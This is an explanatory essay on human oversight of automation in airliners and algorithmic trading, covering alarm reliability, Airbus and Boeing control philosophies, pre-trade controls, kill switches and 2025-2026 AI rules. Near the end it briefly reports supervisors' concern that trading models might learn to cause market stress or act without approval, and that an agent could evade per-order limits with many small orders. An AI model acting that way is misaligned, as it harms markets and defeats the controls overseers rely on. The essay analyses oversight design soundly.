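People are bad at watching for rare failures, so alarms do it for them. But even a good alarm for a rare event can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a failure occurs on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and an alarm detects 99% of these failures but also sounds by mistake on 1 in 1,000 approaches. In a million approaches, it would give 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a pilot who heard it would be right to think it was probably false. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

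Designers can reduce false alarms by making an alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more failures. The same trade-off applies to human checkers. In Gan and Gan's model, the organization that had stopped routine practice could raise its initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% if it accepted false flags on 20% of good work instead of 5%.

Bahner and colleagues describe two ways people can lose trust in an alarm. They may stop acting when it sounds, or stop assuming that all is well when it is silent. Several studies suggest that false alarms and missed failures affect the two kinds of trust differently, although researchers disagree about how separate they are. Adding warnings can therefore make matters worse, as Citigroup's frequent pop-ups may have done.

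Terrain warnings show that the problem of false alarms can be at least partly solved. The United States began requiring them on large airliners in the 1970s, and early versions gave many false warnings. Newer versions compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn earlier and more accurately.

### Hard limits: Airbus and Boeing

A machine can also limit what the operator does. Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has built airliners whose computers normally block dangerous commands. Even if the pilot holds the side stick fully back, the computers keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls. They also prevent the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees.

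Boeing has generally let pilots override the automation. On the 777, the control wheel resists if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further. Boeing also gives pilots more physical feedback than Airbus does. The two control wheels are linked, and the thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the power. On most Airbus aircraft, each pilot's side stick moves independently, and the thrust levers stay still when the autothrust changes the power.

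The Airbus design protects a crew that has stopped watching, while the Boeing design lets a pilot with good reason exceed a limit. Both depend on sensors. In October 2008, false data led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Air France 447 lost its stall protection along with its airspeed readings, just when the crew needed it. Boeing's moving thrust levers help only if someone notices them, which the crews of the Turkish and Sriwijaya Boeings apparently did not.

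Accident rates cannot show which approach is better, because the newest and safest generation in Airbus's statistics includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as Airbus's own aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that each philosophy has its own risks and that consistency matters more than the choice between them. They advise manufacturers to justify any departure from their usual philosophy and explain it to existing users. The 737 MAX is the obvious example of such a departure. Boeing had promised pilots the final say, but the aircraft's software moved the nose without their knowledge.

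### Telling pilots to monitor

Since 2019, an American rule has required the pilot who is not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. The FAA's more detailed *Flightpath Management* is only guidance, so airlines can choose other ways to meet the rules.

The monitoring rule is similar to the "must verify" instruction that did not help Skitka's students. It could still help if airlines respond by moving paperwork and radio calls away from busy parts of the flight. But the FAA had no process for assessing pilots' monitoring in 2016, so there is no good baseline for judging whether crews now miss fewer failures.

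### Why trading rules start with automatic limits

Trading rules rely much less on human vigilance because people react too slowly. The European regulation on algorithmic trading requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A system trading as fast as Knight Capital's router would make about 7,500 trades in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert, whereas a pre-trade control can reject the first bad order.

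Blocking an order by mistake also usually does little harm, because the trader can check it and send it again. An aircraft has no such safe default, since failing to move a control can be as dangerous as moving it.

The American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to a market or let customers do so. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that seem wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. Brokers must control these checks themselves rather than leave them to customers.

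The European regulation is more detailed. A firm must test an algorithm separately from its live trading before using it, then introduce it cautiously, with limits on such things as the number of products it trades and the size of its orders. The firm must also test that its systems can handle twice their recent peak volumes. If a strategy has executed more than a set number of times, an automatic control must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

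Automatic trading limits can create new problems. After the Flash Crash, American markets introduced five-minute pauses for shares whose price moves outside a set band. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent day, there were 1,278 of these pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. The pauses limited sudden price moves, but they also made funds hard to value while the shares in those funds were not trading.

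People still have to set the limits and keep them up to date. In its 2025 review, the FCA found weaknesses mostly in the human work around pre-trade controls rather than in the controls themselves. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists outdated documents, unclear ownership of controls, inconsistent testing records, too few resources for surveillance, and compliance staff whose technical knowledge varied. A limit that nobody owns can stop suiting the market without anyone noticing, as happened with Citigroup's suspension threshold. The review's main strength is that it examined working firms rather than the aftermath of a disaster, but it did not test how quickly their staff would notice a fault.

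### What people must do before and after using a kill switch

A kill switch makes it easy to stop a trading program, but a person usually has to decide to use it. They must recognize that the program is faulty and not just losing money on a bad day, and they must know which program to stop. Stopping everything is safer if they are unsure, but it may interrupt other programs that are reducing the firm's risk.

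Suppose a program is buying $50 million of shares and selling futures of the same value to protect against a fall in the market. Someone uses the switch to stop it after it has bought $30 million of shares and sold $10 million of futures. The firm has $20 million of unprotected shares, and a 2% fall in the market would cost it $400,000. The switch can cancel the remaining orders, but someone has to find out what the program has already traded and decide whether to sell more futures by hand or sell the unprotected shares.

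Staff also need to know that they won't be blamed every time they stop a program unnecessarily. A trader who expects blame will wait for more evidence, and the losses may grow in the meantime. Firms can help by deciding in advance who may stop a program and at what loss or position they must do so. They could also run unannounced drills and time how long staff take to notice a planted fault, stop the right program and work out what remains. The European regulation requires firms to be able to cancel orders immediately, but having that ability doesn't show how quickly a surprised person will use it.

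### AI and smaller crews: rules and proposals in late 2026

New systems could change both jobs, but most of the official documents about them are proposals or guidance. The table separates proposals and guidance from binding rules.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| At least two pilots on large airliners in the United States and Europe | Rule in force |
| American market access rule; European and British rules on algorithmic trading | Rules in force |
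| One pilot alone at the controls during cruise | Proposal; a European study in 2025 did not find it as safe as current practice |
| European standards for AI in aviation | Proposal published in November 2025 |
| European briefing on supervising algorithmic trading, including AI | Guidance published in February 2026; not binding |

Manufacturers and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have studied letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. In a 2025 study commissioned by EASA, researchers could not show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls in today's cockpits. They were concerned that the lone pilot might become ill or fall asleep, that the resting pilot would be groggy after waking, and that nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions. EASA has since turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology that could also support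 two-pilot crews.

Simulator evidence indicates that a second pilot does little to prevent automation bias. This does not support smaller crews, because the second pilot has duties besides catching the machine's mistakes, including taking over if the other pilot is ill, sharing the work in an emergency, and catching ordinary slips.

EASA's 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and includes standards for how people and AI interact. It does not provide for airliners without pilots.

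The British review of algorithmic trading introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued its briefing to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading more consistently. The existing European rules do not mention AI, but according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessments how AI affects their algorithms.

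The briefing also limits how far firms can use a human approver to avoid the rules. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, even if people intervene. Routing and post-trade processing are exceptions. An AI agent that chooses the size of an order would therefore seem to come under the rules even if a trader clicks "approve" each time.

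Other supervisors have described risks without writing new trading rules. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed AI agents that act without human approval among the risks in its oversight report for 2026. Pre-trade controls are useful here too, because they apply to an order whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sent it. But an agent could do harm by sending many small orders that are each within the limits, which makes limits on the firm's total position more important.

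The EU's AI Act more broadly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. Trading algorithms are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and aircraft come under separate aviation rules that must take the Act's requirements into account. Where the Act applies, companies will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, but Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent while AI does the routine work.

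### When more checking doesn't help

Adding a human check can increase the workload without catching more failures. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that overseers can miss errors, introduce new ones, or be responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. An extra check can then create an illusion of control, and it may make everyone else less careful.

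Requiring a reviewer to approve every order can make the reviewer less likely to catch a faulty one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer has an hour to check 60 orders, one of which is faulty. The reviewer has a 20% chance of recognizing the faulty order after one minute on it, and an 80% chance after three minutes. Checking all 60 orders for a minute each therefore gives a 20% chance of catching the fault. Checking 20 orders at random for three minutes each gives about a 27% chance, or more if the reviewer can pick out the riskier orders.

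People can handle what designers did not foresee, which is the usual argument for keeping them involved. The crew of Qantas 32 did so when they set aside alerts that no longer made sense, as did Tyler Capital's staff when they lost both cables to their program. No list of preset limits could have covered everything that happened on those days. This is a reason to have capable people available, but not to make them approve every routine step.

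Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing individual outputs in real time from overseeing a system over a longer period, when people can redesign it or change how others use it. Trading firms can move much of the human work to this slower kind of oversight. Automatic limits can stop bad orders while staff review the limits, investigate small failures and practice for large ones. Airlines can do this only in part. They can study flight data for months and improve training, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects over the ocean still has to fly the aircraft at once.
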